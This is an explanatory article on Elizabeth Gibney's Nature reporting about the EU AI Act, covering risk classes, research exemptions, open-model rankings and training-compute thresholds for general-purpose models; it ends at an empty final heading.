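# Elizabeth Gibney's reporting on the EU AI Act and what the law means for research

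## Gibney's articles and the law they explained

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions on others, and places separate duties on the suppliers of large models such as those behind ChatGPT. In February 2024, after the EU's institutions had agreed on the law but before they adopted it, the journalist Elizabeth Gibney explained in the journal *Nature* what it would mean for scientists.

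Gibney joined *Nature* in 2013. Before that, according to a speaker's biography, ScienceWriters Meeting's *Elizabeth Gibney*, she worked for Times Higher Education and the science-policy publications Research Fortnight and Research Europe, and spent two years as a staff writer at CERN, Europe's high-energy physics laboratory. She mainly covers physics, but her author page, Scientific American's *Elizabeth Gibney*, also includes reports on the Chinese model DeepSeek and on how readily chatbots fabricate papers.

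### The two articles

*What the EU's tough AI law means for research and ChatGPT* (Gibney, 2024) is a two-page news report for scientists, published in the issue of 29 February. According to the one-line summary in its bibliographic record, the Act is the world's first major legislation on AI and strictly regulates general-purpose models. These models are trained on large amounts of data and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

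Gibney's second article, "Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open: here's a ranking", was published on 19 June 2024. According to its standfirst, as reproduced by the Open Source Initiative, a body that promotes open-source software, many of the language models behind chatbots are claimed to be open, but access to their code and training data is restricted. The same day, OpenUK, a London non-profit that promotes open technology, published a note on the article, *Nature reports Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open* (Lwin, 2024). In it, OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, calls a sliding scale a useful and practical way to analyse openness. Openness matters under the Act because providers of open-source models have fewer duties. This account is based on the records of Gibney's two articles and on other sources, not on the articles' full text.

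### From the 2021 proposal to the law of 2024

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and built it on product law. Michael Veale, who teaches law at University College London, described it in Scientific American's *Europe’s New AI Rules Could Go Global* as an adaptation of the EU's product regulation, which also covers toys and food. Such rules start from a product's purpose. The maker of a tool for reading medical scans can test it for that one purpose, but a model that writes verse, computer code and medical advice has no particular purpose.

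This became a practical problem in the middle of the negotiations. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online's chronology. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised EU legislators.

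Wim Nuijten, scientific director of the AI institute at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), said in a November 2023 interview that the draft's high-risk class did not cover generative systems (TU/e, *Finding the balance between ethics and innovation in AI*, 2023). The class covered systems "intended for" sensitive settings, he said, and nobody intends a chatbot for one. He would have changed the words to "can be used for". The legislators instead wrote a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

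The negotiators disagreed about how much to put in the chapter. The Parliament's position of June 2023 defined foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and leaned towards protecting fundamental rights. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the member states that challenged this approach in the autumn. Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023, after a session of about a day and a half. Gstrein and colleagues find the resulting duties somewhat relaxed compared with the Parliament's version. The chapter was strict compared with the 2021 proposal, which was written before such models were in wide use, but mild compared with what the Parliament had wanted, so the word "strictly" in the summary of Gibney's article depends on the comparison. "First" needs a qualification too. In the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial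 Intelligence Act*, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of the first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The word "comprehensive" matters because companies in China already needed a licence to offer generative AI to the public, as Susan Hommerson, a policy officer at TU/e, pointed out in the same interview as Nuijten.

The member states' representatives approved the compromise text on 2 February 2024. Five days later, Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) said that any further amendments would be purely editorial. The Parliament voted on 13 March, with 523 members in favour, 46 against and 49 abstaining. The Council followed on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Gibney's first article preceded the adopted text by two weeks, when the substance was settled but no one yet had to comply with any of it.

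### Risk classes and general-purpose models

For most AI, the Act's duties depend on how it is used. The table lists the four classes as Gstrein and colleagues describe them. The examples come mainly from *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's announcement of its vote.

| Class | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of facial images; emotion recognition at work and in schools | Prohibition |
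| High risk | Systems used in education, employment, healthcare, critical infrastructure or border control | Duties to assess and reduce risks, keep logs, ensure accuracy and transparency, and provide human oversight |
| Limited risk | Deepfakes | Duty to label the content |
| Low or minimal risk | Systems outside the other classes | No specific duties |

The law treats general-purpose models separately from these classes and divides them into two tiers. Every provider in the lower tier must publish a summary of the content used to train the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, give technical information to companies that build the model into their own systems, and give documentation to the authorities on request. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the last two requirements, on the assumption that the information is already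 public.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. These additional duties apply even to models released under an open licence.

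A model enters the upper tier if training it takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), in which case the provider has to notify the Commission. The Commission may also designate a model using seven criteria, which include reach, for example 10,000 registered business users. Gstrein and colleagues find the criteria vague and the compute threshold overly precise, and suspect that legislators wanted to give the authorities a means of investigating the biggest models of the day. The definitions are also in tension, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises with every new release, while the compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it. In December 2023, Popular Science's *EU’s powerful AI Act is here. But is it too late?* cited a Bloomberg estimate that only OpenAI's GPT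 would qualify for the upper tier.

### Provider, market and service

Whether any of this applies to a scientist depends on a few legal terms, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. The definition covers public authorities and "other" bodies as well as companies, so a university can be a provider.

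Placing a system or model on the market means supplying it for the first time, as part of a commercial activity, for others to distribute or use in the EU. A free release can count. A doctoral student who posts a model for free on a public repository may therefore be placing it on the market, depending on whether the release is part of a commercial activity.

Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, and the developer's own use counts. A university that builds software to rank applicants and runs it in its own admissions office has put a system into service, even if it never sells or publishes the software. It has also done so in education, one of the listed high-risk areas. Only systems can be put into service. The developer of a model without a system built around it becomes a provider by placing the model on the market.

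### What researchers expected

Researchers had been arguing about these provisions for about a year, in open letters, essays and interviews with other outlets, when Gibney's first article appeared. Much of the argument was about open models. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) noted that the early drafts did not treat them as a separate category. In April 2023 LAION, a non-profit network that develops open datasets and models, sent *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, supported by the computer scientists Sepp Hochreiter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Bernhard Schölkopf and many others. The letter asked for relief from rules designed for closed commercial services, duties in proportion to risk, and public supercomputers on which academics could study large models. It argued that without open models, European scientists would depend on a handful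 of foreign firms and could not examine systems of public importance. The research group EleutherAI objected that the draft did not distinguish between Google, a non-profit laboratory and a hobbyist who adjusts a model at home.

LAION went further that September, urging legislators in its *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act* to regulate the uses of AI and leave the models alone. Yann LeCun of Facebook also supported the recommendations. The final Act still contains a chapter on models, but LAION got a good part of what it had asked for on documentation. LAION based its case largely on safety, arguing that outsiders can inspect an open model and repair its faults. They can also alter it for the worse, and Gstrein and colleagues expect malicious users to tweak open models to get around the Act's requirement to mark synthetic content.

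Universities worried instead about the duties the law attached to high-risk AI. Hommerson told TU/e that practically all of the university's AI research would fall into the high-risk class, because it serves medicine or other high technology, and that a university could hardly meet those duties. An early draft excluded research "unless" certain conditions held, and Hommerson thought this left no real exemption. In February 2023 Hommerson went to the European Parliament to ask for a total exemption, and by November the draft contained one. Hommerson still expected difficulties because the line between research and development is not fixed, tests under real conditions bring stricter rules, and a company that turns a university's model into a product will want assurances from the researchers who made it.

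Hommerson and two colleagues raised the same doubts again after the Parliament's vote, in an op-ed for the alliance EuroTech Universities (2024). They reported that many researchers were pleased with the exemption, but said that legislators would have to keep it from becoming a loophole and that the boundary between research and commerce needed clarifying, above all for foundation models. They also argued that good research tends to end in a product, so a law that treats research and products differently puts an obstacle where universities are supposed to hand their work over.

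Dirk Hovy, a computer scientist at Bocconi University in Milan, was more optimistic. In *What does the EU AI Act mean for Research?*, Hovy (2023) granted that paperwork might make Europe less attractive to AI researchers but thought that better documentation would make research more thorough. Hovy also expected the Act to bring new funding and create demand for ways to meet its requirements. According to Hovy, academics mainly objected to the use of computing operations to define systemic risk, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation and computing keeps getting cheaper, so regulators who revise the figure are on "a constant wild goose chase". Hovy describes the unit as a measure of a computer's speed, whereas the Act counts the total operations used in training, but the objection applies to either measure.

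Few commentators expected strong enforcement. Veale told Scientific American that private standards bodies would work out the requirements in practice and that enforcement would probably be low. Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed to the EU's data protection law, whose enforcement had been patchy and slow to start. Hommerson could imagine large companies paying the fines, making some adjustments and carrying on. Some critics thought the law itself required too little. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights told Popular Science that rights advocates would have preferred mandatory risk assessments for all developers of AI systems, a rule that might have been worse for researchers.

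Statements like these are good evidence of where a law is in dispute, but much weaker evidence of its effects. When a lobbyist for universities and the builders of open datasets both complain that a draft treats them like large companies, the draft probably has a problem of scope, even though each has an interest in saying so. On effects, Hovy expected more money for research, while Hommerson said that start-ups were already leaving for the United States, partly because of uncertainty about the Act. Neither offered figures, and nobody could have measured the law's effects in 2023 because it was not yet in force. Some of the commentary was also out of date within weeks. Hovy and the critics in Popular Science were judging a deal whose final text was not yet public, and a draft that a journalist leaked on 22 January 2024 showed changes of wording. Scientific American reported that these included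 an exemption for open-source models.

Once the text was adopted, some of these expectations could be examined. Lawyers could ask whether a university laboratory is really exempt, and at what point in a project the exemption ends. Computer scientists could check whether training compute and openness, the two properties that determine which obligations apply to a model's provider, are sound criteria. It was bound to take longest to find out whether the authorities can enforce the rules, because the 2024 text did not allow the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models before August 2026.

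## What legal analysis says about the research exemptions

The Act has two general exemptions for research, both in Article 2, and separate wording for general-purpose models. Most legal scholars who have studied these provisions accept that work inside a laboratory is exempt, but they are much less sure about publishing a model or trying out a system on live data, both ordinary parts of AI research. They use doctrinal analysis, deriving possible readings from a law's wording, its purpose and its relation to other laws. This can show that a reading is tenable or that two provisions conflict, but not how a court or a regulator will decide. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) points out that there is no case law yet.

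### Article 2(6): systems built and used only for science

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which their makers developed them and put them into service. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, call this the scientific-use exemption. It sets one condition for development and another for use, and each can be met or not, which gives four combinations.

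| Purpose of development | Purpose of use | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | Research only | Yes |
| Research only | Not only research | No |
| Not only research | Research only | Unclear |
| Not only research | Not only research | No |

The unclear case can easily arise, for example when a team starts to build a tool that detects melanoma in hospital patients, gives up the clinical plan, and uses the finished system only for research. The exemption's literal wording does not cover this system, but Meszaros and colleagues consider it illogical to regulate a system that never leaves research. They are more certain that the exemption does not apply when a university buys a company's lung cancer software and uses it only for studies, because the company did not develop the software for science alone. Recital 25, as reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, supports their view, since any system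 that "may be used" for research remains subject to the Act unless it was made and is used solely for science. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* gives the university's researchers the same advice.

This reading also affects the study of banned AI. The Act prohibits using certain systems as well as selling them, so a laboratory that runs another organisation's emotion-recognition software to examine it could be liable as a user. Wernick and Meding see very little room for such research, even though it might help people build more trustworthy systems.

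The Act does not define scientific research, and EU law has no common definition. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research by its controlled conditions and small scale (under one tonne of a substance a year), and product-oriented research by its aim of developing a product. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific, while finding ways to use graphics processors more efficiently would be product-oriented.

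Pistillo doubts the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is scientific research on an enormous scale, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets no size limit on what counts as scientific research. A GDPR recital includes technological development and privately funded research, so a court that followed the GDPR would exempt much more than one that followed REACH. Purpose is no more reliable a criterion than scale, since a company may use a finding in a product a year later even if nobody intended it for one.

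Scholars disagree about whom this vagueness harms. In a 2025 article, "In Search of the Lost Research Exemption", law professor Michèle Finck argued that researchers cannot tell when their work falls within the Act. According to a University of Tübingen summary, Finck thinks the exemptions may not give research the protection legislators intended.

Liane Colonna of Stockholm University had warned of the opposite danger two years earlier. Colonna argued that the proposed Act ignored how often modern projects combine public and private partners, and so allowed either kind of partner to use the exemption to avoid duties under the Act. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) summarises this argument. Meszaros and colleagues find the same weakness in the adopted text, under which a company could develop a product in the name of science and delay the costs of compliance. The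 two dangers are hard to reduce together because a generous reading of "scientific" would reassure universities but also protect the research divisions of large companies.

### Article 2(8): development before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Meszaros and colleagues call this the development-phase exemption. It applies equally to commercial developers and universities, even if they intend to sell the result. Pistillo distinguishes it from Article 2(6), which covers finished systems used for research, whereas Article 2(8) covers work on unfinished ones. Once a developer releases the result of exempt work, the Act applies to that result.

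It is less clear what happens to the earlier stages. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) ask whether a trained model must then be checked for compliance all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. Wernick and Meding observe that companies that want a lawful product have to plan for compliance during the research phase anyway.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The Act does not separately define "real-world conditions". For such testing, developers of high-risk systems need a testing plan, the participants' consent and approval from the authorities. Alternatively, they can test in a regulatory sandbox, a trial environment that an authority supervises.

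Meszaros and colleagues examine the gap with a hypothetical hospital system. A device in a consulting room records conversations, diagnoses and patient data and sends them to a laboratory, where the developers test the system's predictions. No doctor or patient sees any output. If the developers intend the system for diagnosis, running it unseen may still count as testing it for that purpose, and the rules on consent, approval and time limits would then apply. If they are only checking the hardware, the data connection or the effect of background noise, the work may still count as development.

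Bizzaro and Napolitano draw the line earlier, at the use of real data in a real environment. Meszaros and colleagues stay closer to the wording of the Act, which ties real-world testing to the intended purpose. The practical drawback of their reading is that an inspector would have to find out what the developers were trying to learn from the recordings. They list several ways a developer might try to get around the Act, including silent recording, testing on patients in India, feeding live data into a supposed simulation, and submitting one part of a diagnostic platform for approval while the undeclared parts benefit from the same trial. They expect such schemes to fail where people in the EU are affected, since the Act also covers systems hosted abroad whose output is used in the EU.

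### General-purpose models and the weight of a recital

Part of the research exemption for general-purpose models is in their definition. Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97 repeats this exclusion for the duties on providers. Recital 109 is broader. It exempts people who develop or use models for scientific research from those duties, without limiting the exemption to the time before release. Read alone, it would exempt a university group that publishes a large language model.

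Recitals, however, are not binding. They form the preamble of an EU law and give the legislators' reasons, while the articles contain the binding provisions. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989, in *Casa Fleischhandels*, that a recital may help to interpret a rule. Pistillo cites a line of judgments from 1998 to 2026 holding that it may not depart from the rule. Recital 109 refers to people who "develop *or* use" models for research, whereas Article 2(6) requires both development and use for that purpose. Pistillo concludes that the recital cannot replace the article's two conditions with one. A researcher can therefore cite Recital 109 to support a lenient reading of an unclear term, but not to claim an exemption that the articles do not contain.

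Recitals can also count against researchers. Pistillo reads Recital 97 to mean that a developer who builds a general-purpose model into a system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. A university that trained its own language model and used it to run a campus chatbot could then become a provider without publishing anything.

Legal analysts disagree even about how these provisions relate to Article 2. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI models" but don't mention general-purpose ones. Wernick and Meding infer that general-purpose models are covered only by the exemptions written specifically for them, while Pistillo applies Article 2(6) to them as well.

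### Does publication end the exemption?

Wernick and Meding presented their argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Such conferences encourage researchers to publish code and models with their papers, and many do. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends once a developer places a system on the market, which can happen through a free release, and Article 2(6) mentions only systems "put into service". Wernick and Meding conclude that an upload can end both exemptions and trigger the provider's duties, possibly for the whole project. This could happen to company researchers who intended to comply once the product was ready.

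The argument is weakest on whether publication is part of research. Wernick and Meding use a dictionary definition of research as systematic investigation, and suggest that one can investigate without uploading anything. They admit that uploading could equally be an integral part of science. Other scientists need the model to check the result, and a court would be unlikely to rely on a dictionary definition to decide the question.

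The argument from the wording of Article 2(6) is stronger, but not everyone reads the article this way. Meszaros and colleagues treat placing a system on the market like putting it into service, so a release purely for research would remain exempt. The text favours Wernick and Meding's reading. Oddly, though, their reading means that a laboratory could give its system to a collaborator under the exemption but lose the exemption by offering the same system to all scientists. Against the lenient reading, Hacker, Engel and Mauer, whom Pistillo quotes, argued in 2023 that a public release is unlikely to have science as its sole purpose.

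One of the four objections Wernick and Meding consider is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science, so it should not count against researchers that the Act does not mention academic publication. They answer that the legislators protected this freedom through the exemptions, which do not take publication into account. This does not fully answer the objection, because a court could use the Charter to interpret an ambiguous exemption generously.

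The objection that academic publication is not a commercial activity matters more. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Authorities decide case by case, considering how regular the supplies are, what the product is, who supplies it and with what intentions. Non-profit bodies can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count.

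Wernick and Meding favour a much broader reading of "commercial" that covers professional activity generally. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, that its definition of a provider includes public authorities, and that many high-risk uses are in public administration. A narrow reading, in their view, would exclude public bodies and defeat the law's purpose. This is doubtful, because a public authority that builds a system for its own use puts it into service, and the definition of putting into service has no commercial condition. The Act would therefore still apply to such bodies if "commercial" kept its ordinary meaning. Finck, in a 2026 commentary that Wernick and Meding cite, also finds the term ambiguous, especially where different kinds of partners work together. How the Act treats most academic releases depends on this unresolved question.

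One could also object that product-safety law concerns finished products, which come from industry, not science. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act goes beyond product safety, and that an AI system that adapts after release may never be finished. A court that accepted their reply would still have to ask whether the researchers had placed the system on the market, which again depends on commercial activity.

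Wernick and Meding accept the remaining objection, that some AI research ought to be regulated, but think duties designed for manufacturers are the wrong way to do it. They would prefer safeguards that fit the research process, where the Act has only a recital about recognised ethical standards. How the law should regulate research does not affect what Article 2 means now.

They estimate a more than 50% chance that the Act will influence research. They base this on an analogy with the GDPR, which caused difficulties for biomedical research that became apparent only over time, not on measured effects of the AI Act.

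### An example: a CV-screening model with a web demo

Suppose a team at a European university trains a model to rank job applicants by their CVs, for a paper on bias in hiring. When the paper appears, the team posts the model's weights (the numerical values that result from training) on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, along with a web demo where visitors paste a CV and receive a score. The model can only score CVs, so the rules for general-purpose models do not apply.

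Several steps are fairly clear:

- While the team trains the model and tests it on stored CVs, Article 2(8) exempts the work from the Act. Data protection law still applies to the CVs.
- If a company runs the unfinished system on incoming applications, this is probably real-world testing, even if no recruiter sees the scores. The reasoning is the same as for the silent hospital device.
- If the university's personnel office uses the system to shortlist candidates, neither exemption applies, because the system is then in service for a purpose other than research.

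The risk class is also fairly clear. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high risk. Article 6(3) excludes some systems in the listed areas from this class, but the law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that this exception may be narrower than many providers expect.

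The team could reply that it intended the demo for research, not recruitment, since the risk class depends on the provider's stated purpose. Wernick and Meding think this defence is possible and suggest calling such releases "pre-compliant research publications", but they do not think it would hold where the risks to fundamental rights are obvious. Providers also have to account for foreseeable misuse, and a recruiter could easily use a public page that scores any CV.

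High-risk duties apply to systems, and weights without an interface are only a model, so the team would run less risk if it published the weights without the demo. This is not certain, because Wernick and Meding think that uploading a model to certain repositories could turn it into a system. The demo is a system because it has an interface. A free and open-source licence would not help, since that exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

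Whether the team has placed the demo on the market then depends on whether the upload was a "commercial activity". By the Blue Guide's criteria, a single free upload by a public university that plans no product looks more like a charity's occasional supply than like business. The case for calling it non-commercial is weaker if the laboratory releases tools regularly, if a recruitment firm paid for the project, or if the researchers are founding a company to sell the model. On Wernick and Meding's broad reading, even the single free upload would count as commercial, because publishing papers is the researchers' profession.

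If offering the demo counts as placing it on the market, the university is the provider of a high-risk system. Once the delayed duties apply, the university must meet them for as long as the system exists, even after publication. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million. If offering the demo does not count, the university may still have put it into service by supplying it to users, which requires no commercial activity. The university would then have to rely on the exemption in Article 2(6) and show that research was the demo's only purpose.

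### The promised guidance

Guidelines from the Commission could make such cases easier to judge, although only the courts can give binding interpretations of the Act. In its late-2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in 2026, the Commission recognised the need for guidelines on Article 2(6) and 2(8). Wernick and Meding report that it cited research in medical AI as the reason for urgency. In early December 2025 the Commission announced a series of guidelines for the following year, as MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported. The announcement, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, mentions requests for clearer guidance on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development. The Commission's *Supporting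 the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* repeated this on 30 January 2026.

The guidance on the exemptions does not appear to have been published. An update by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) at the end of July covers guidelines on high-risk classification and general-purpose AI, but none on research. In October the Commission issued a new edition of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which advises scientists on using AI tools but does not address the exemptions for AI they develop.

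Guidelines written mainly for medical research might not help the CV-screening team. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to explain how models differ from systems, when academic publication creates legal duties, and whether a disclaimer or licence can restrict a published model to research. They also ask that universities that must comply receive the same relief as small companies.

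## What measurement says about open models and the compute threshold

Gibney's June 2024 article was about openness, which together with training compute largely decides the duties of a general-purpose model's provider.

### The open-source exemption

The open-source exemption covers the two documentation duties and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, also frees providers based outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the summary of training content are still required. To qualify, a provider must release the model without monetising it, under a licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

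The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have all the duties, including these three. Outsiders can inspect published weights, but publication does not test a model for dangerous abilities or make it safer.

### Scoring openness

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, the study that Gibney covered, scored 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers described them as open. The two authors, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, used 14 dimensions:

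- **Availability (five):** the source code, the training data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights of the fine-tuned version that users talk to.
- **Documentation (six):** notes on the code, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card (a standard summary of a model's design and test results) and a data sheet (the equivalent for training data).
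- **Access (three):** an installable software package, an interface through which other programs can use the model, and the licence.

A system earned one point on each dimension if it was open, half a point if it was partly open and nothing if it was closed. All dimensions had equal weight. For image generators, the researchers replaced the two dimensions on fine-tuning with watermarking and the filtering of users' prompts.

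The highest scores for openness went to OLMo Instruct from the research institute AllenAI, BloomZ from the BigScience Workshop and AmberChat from LLM360. Models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked lower. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators shared their weights and little else, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the researchers included as a closed reference. Among image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out for openness.

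BloomZ and Meta's Llama 2 are both called "open source", but BloomZ is much more open. The BloomZ team published its training code and described its data in detail. Meta published only scripts for running Llama 2, required users to fill in a consent form before downloading the weights, and described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call it open-washing when a company claims credit for openness but withholds the information outsiders need to examine its model. They argue that the Act rewards this, because if the exemption depends on the licence, a company can avoid the documentation duties by openly licensing its weights, the part of a model that is hardest to understand. They compare this with the fair trade label on coffee, which large companies adopted and then helped to weaken. They propose judging openness by degrees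 and on many dimensions, which makes it harder for a company to qualify by opening only the easiest part.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse were writing about the February 2024 draft, and the Commission has since tightened the conditions for the exemption. A licence alone no longer suffices. The provider must also publish the architecture and usage information, but not the training data. A company can therefore release its weights under a permissive licence, meet these conditions, and claim the exemption while disclosing nothing about its data beyond the compulsory summary. How much outsiders learn about the data depends largely on how detailed that summary has to be. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected intense lobbying over its template, which the Commission has since issued.

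### Openness in 2026

The researchers who produced the 2024 scores, which are now out of date, went on to found the European Open Source AI Index. It contained 123 systems as of its 27 August 2026 update and appears to list them from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, comes first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. OpenAI's GPT OSS and DeepSeek R1 are near the middle, while Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Alibaba's Qwen are in the last third. Cohere's Command A, xAI's Grok 2 and Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, come last.

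The pattern of 2024 has mostly held, with research groups at the top and the best-known companies much lower. But two speech models, Meta's Omnilingual ASR and OpenAI's Whisper, are among the first twenty, so a company can be fairly open with one model and secretive about another. This supports the advice in Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), a guide to the index by its founders, that users should ask how open a model is and in what respects. The founders now count 15 features.

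Full openness is also rare on a separate index that uses different weights. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in December 2025, none of the models it had evaluated reached the maximum score. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* awards each component up to three points, for a maximum of 18, which the firm rescales to 100. Data account for up to six of the 18 points, so a model can lose up to a third of the points if its developer keeps the training data secret.

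Scores of this kind record what a developer has disclosed, only part of which is checked. They do not measure whether a model is safe. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that their assessment of training data is fairly superficial, since even the most open developers in their survey described their data without sharing them directly. Equal weighting also produces odd results, such as a peer-reviewed paper counting as much as the training data.

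A high score doesn't settle a model's legal status either. The licence for BloomZ's weights forbids certain harmful uses. The researchers count such licences as open, but a regulator might question whether they are "free and open-source". International terminology is also still developing. The digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a "shared language" on AI openness on 29 May 2026, according to *Open source in the AI age*, a post on a forum for open-source lawyers and developers.

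### Which models are general-purpose

The open-source exemption and systemic-risk rules discussed here apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines without a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, nor is one that only plays chess or predicts the weather. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

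The Commission raised the compute threshold after a public consultation because several of the examples in its earlier draft were models that academic groups or research non-profits had trained purely for research, using less than 10^23 FLOP. It decided that such models were not representative of those the Act should cover. Many small university models will therefore fall outside the chapter on general-purpose models, however the courts interpret the research exemptions.

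Fine-tuning someone else's model seldom makes a laboratory a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the laboratory becomes one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and the new data. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* are dated 18 July 2025 on the official publication page, but the law firm Mayer Brown gives 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another. Both passages almost certainly refer to the 2025 document, since the firm describes the same 10^23 criterion and the same open-source exemption, and no separate 2026 version seems to exist.

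### Calculating training compute

The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. Developers of language models can estimate their position with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and then about four more to work out how to correct the model.

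| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6ND | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | About at the general-purpose criterion |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below the systemic-risk threshold |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above the systemic-risk threshold |

The last two rows correspond to Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has the same figures for them. As long as the larger model is presumed to pose systemic risk, an open licence cannot exempt its provider from the documentation duties. The smaller model would have crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations with about 24 trillion training tokens. The most open systems are less likely to cross it. The OLMo model in the openness index has 32 billion parameters and would need about 52 trillion tokens.

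Crossing the compute threshold creates only a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can submit arguments against the classification at the same time. The additional duties end if the Commission accepts those arguments, but if it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

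The legal paper *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the presumption concerns only "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines systemic risk in a separate article, so on the paper's reading, a model must meet both definitions. A provider could then concede that its model is among the most capable and still argue that it poses no systemic risk.

### How many models are above the line

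In December 2023, Bloomberg expected only OpenAI's GPT to qualify. Epoch AI has since identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and several Chinese companies. It thinks another 22 are probably below the threshold but cannot rule them out. The list stops in mid-2025 and counts all versions of a model as one, so the number at the end of 2026 must be considerably higher.

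Epoch rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision, because most developers no longer publish the details. Without them, Epoch often infers compute from test results, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing the model above the threshold. Outside observers can therefore be confident about models far above the threshold but not about those near it.

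Regulators who doubt a company's report have the same difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect undisclosed training runs.

### The dispute over compute as a filter

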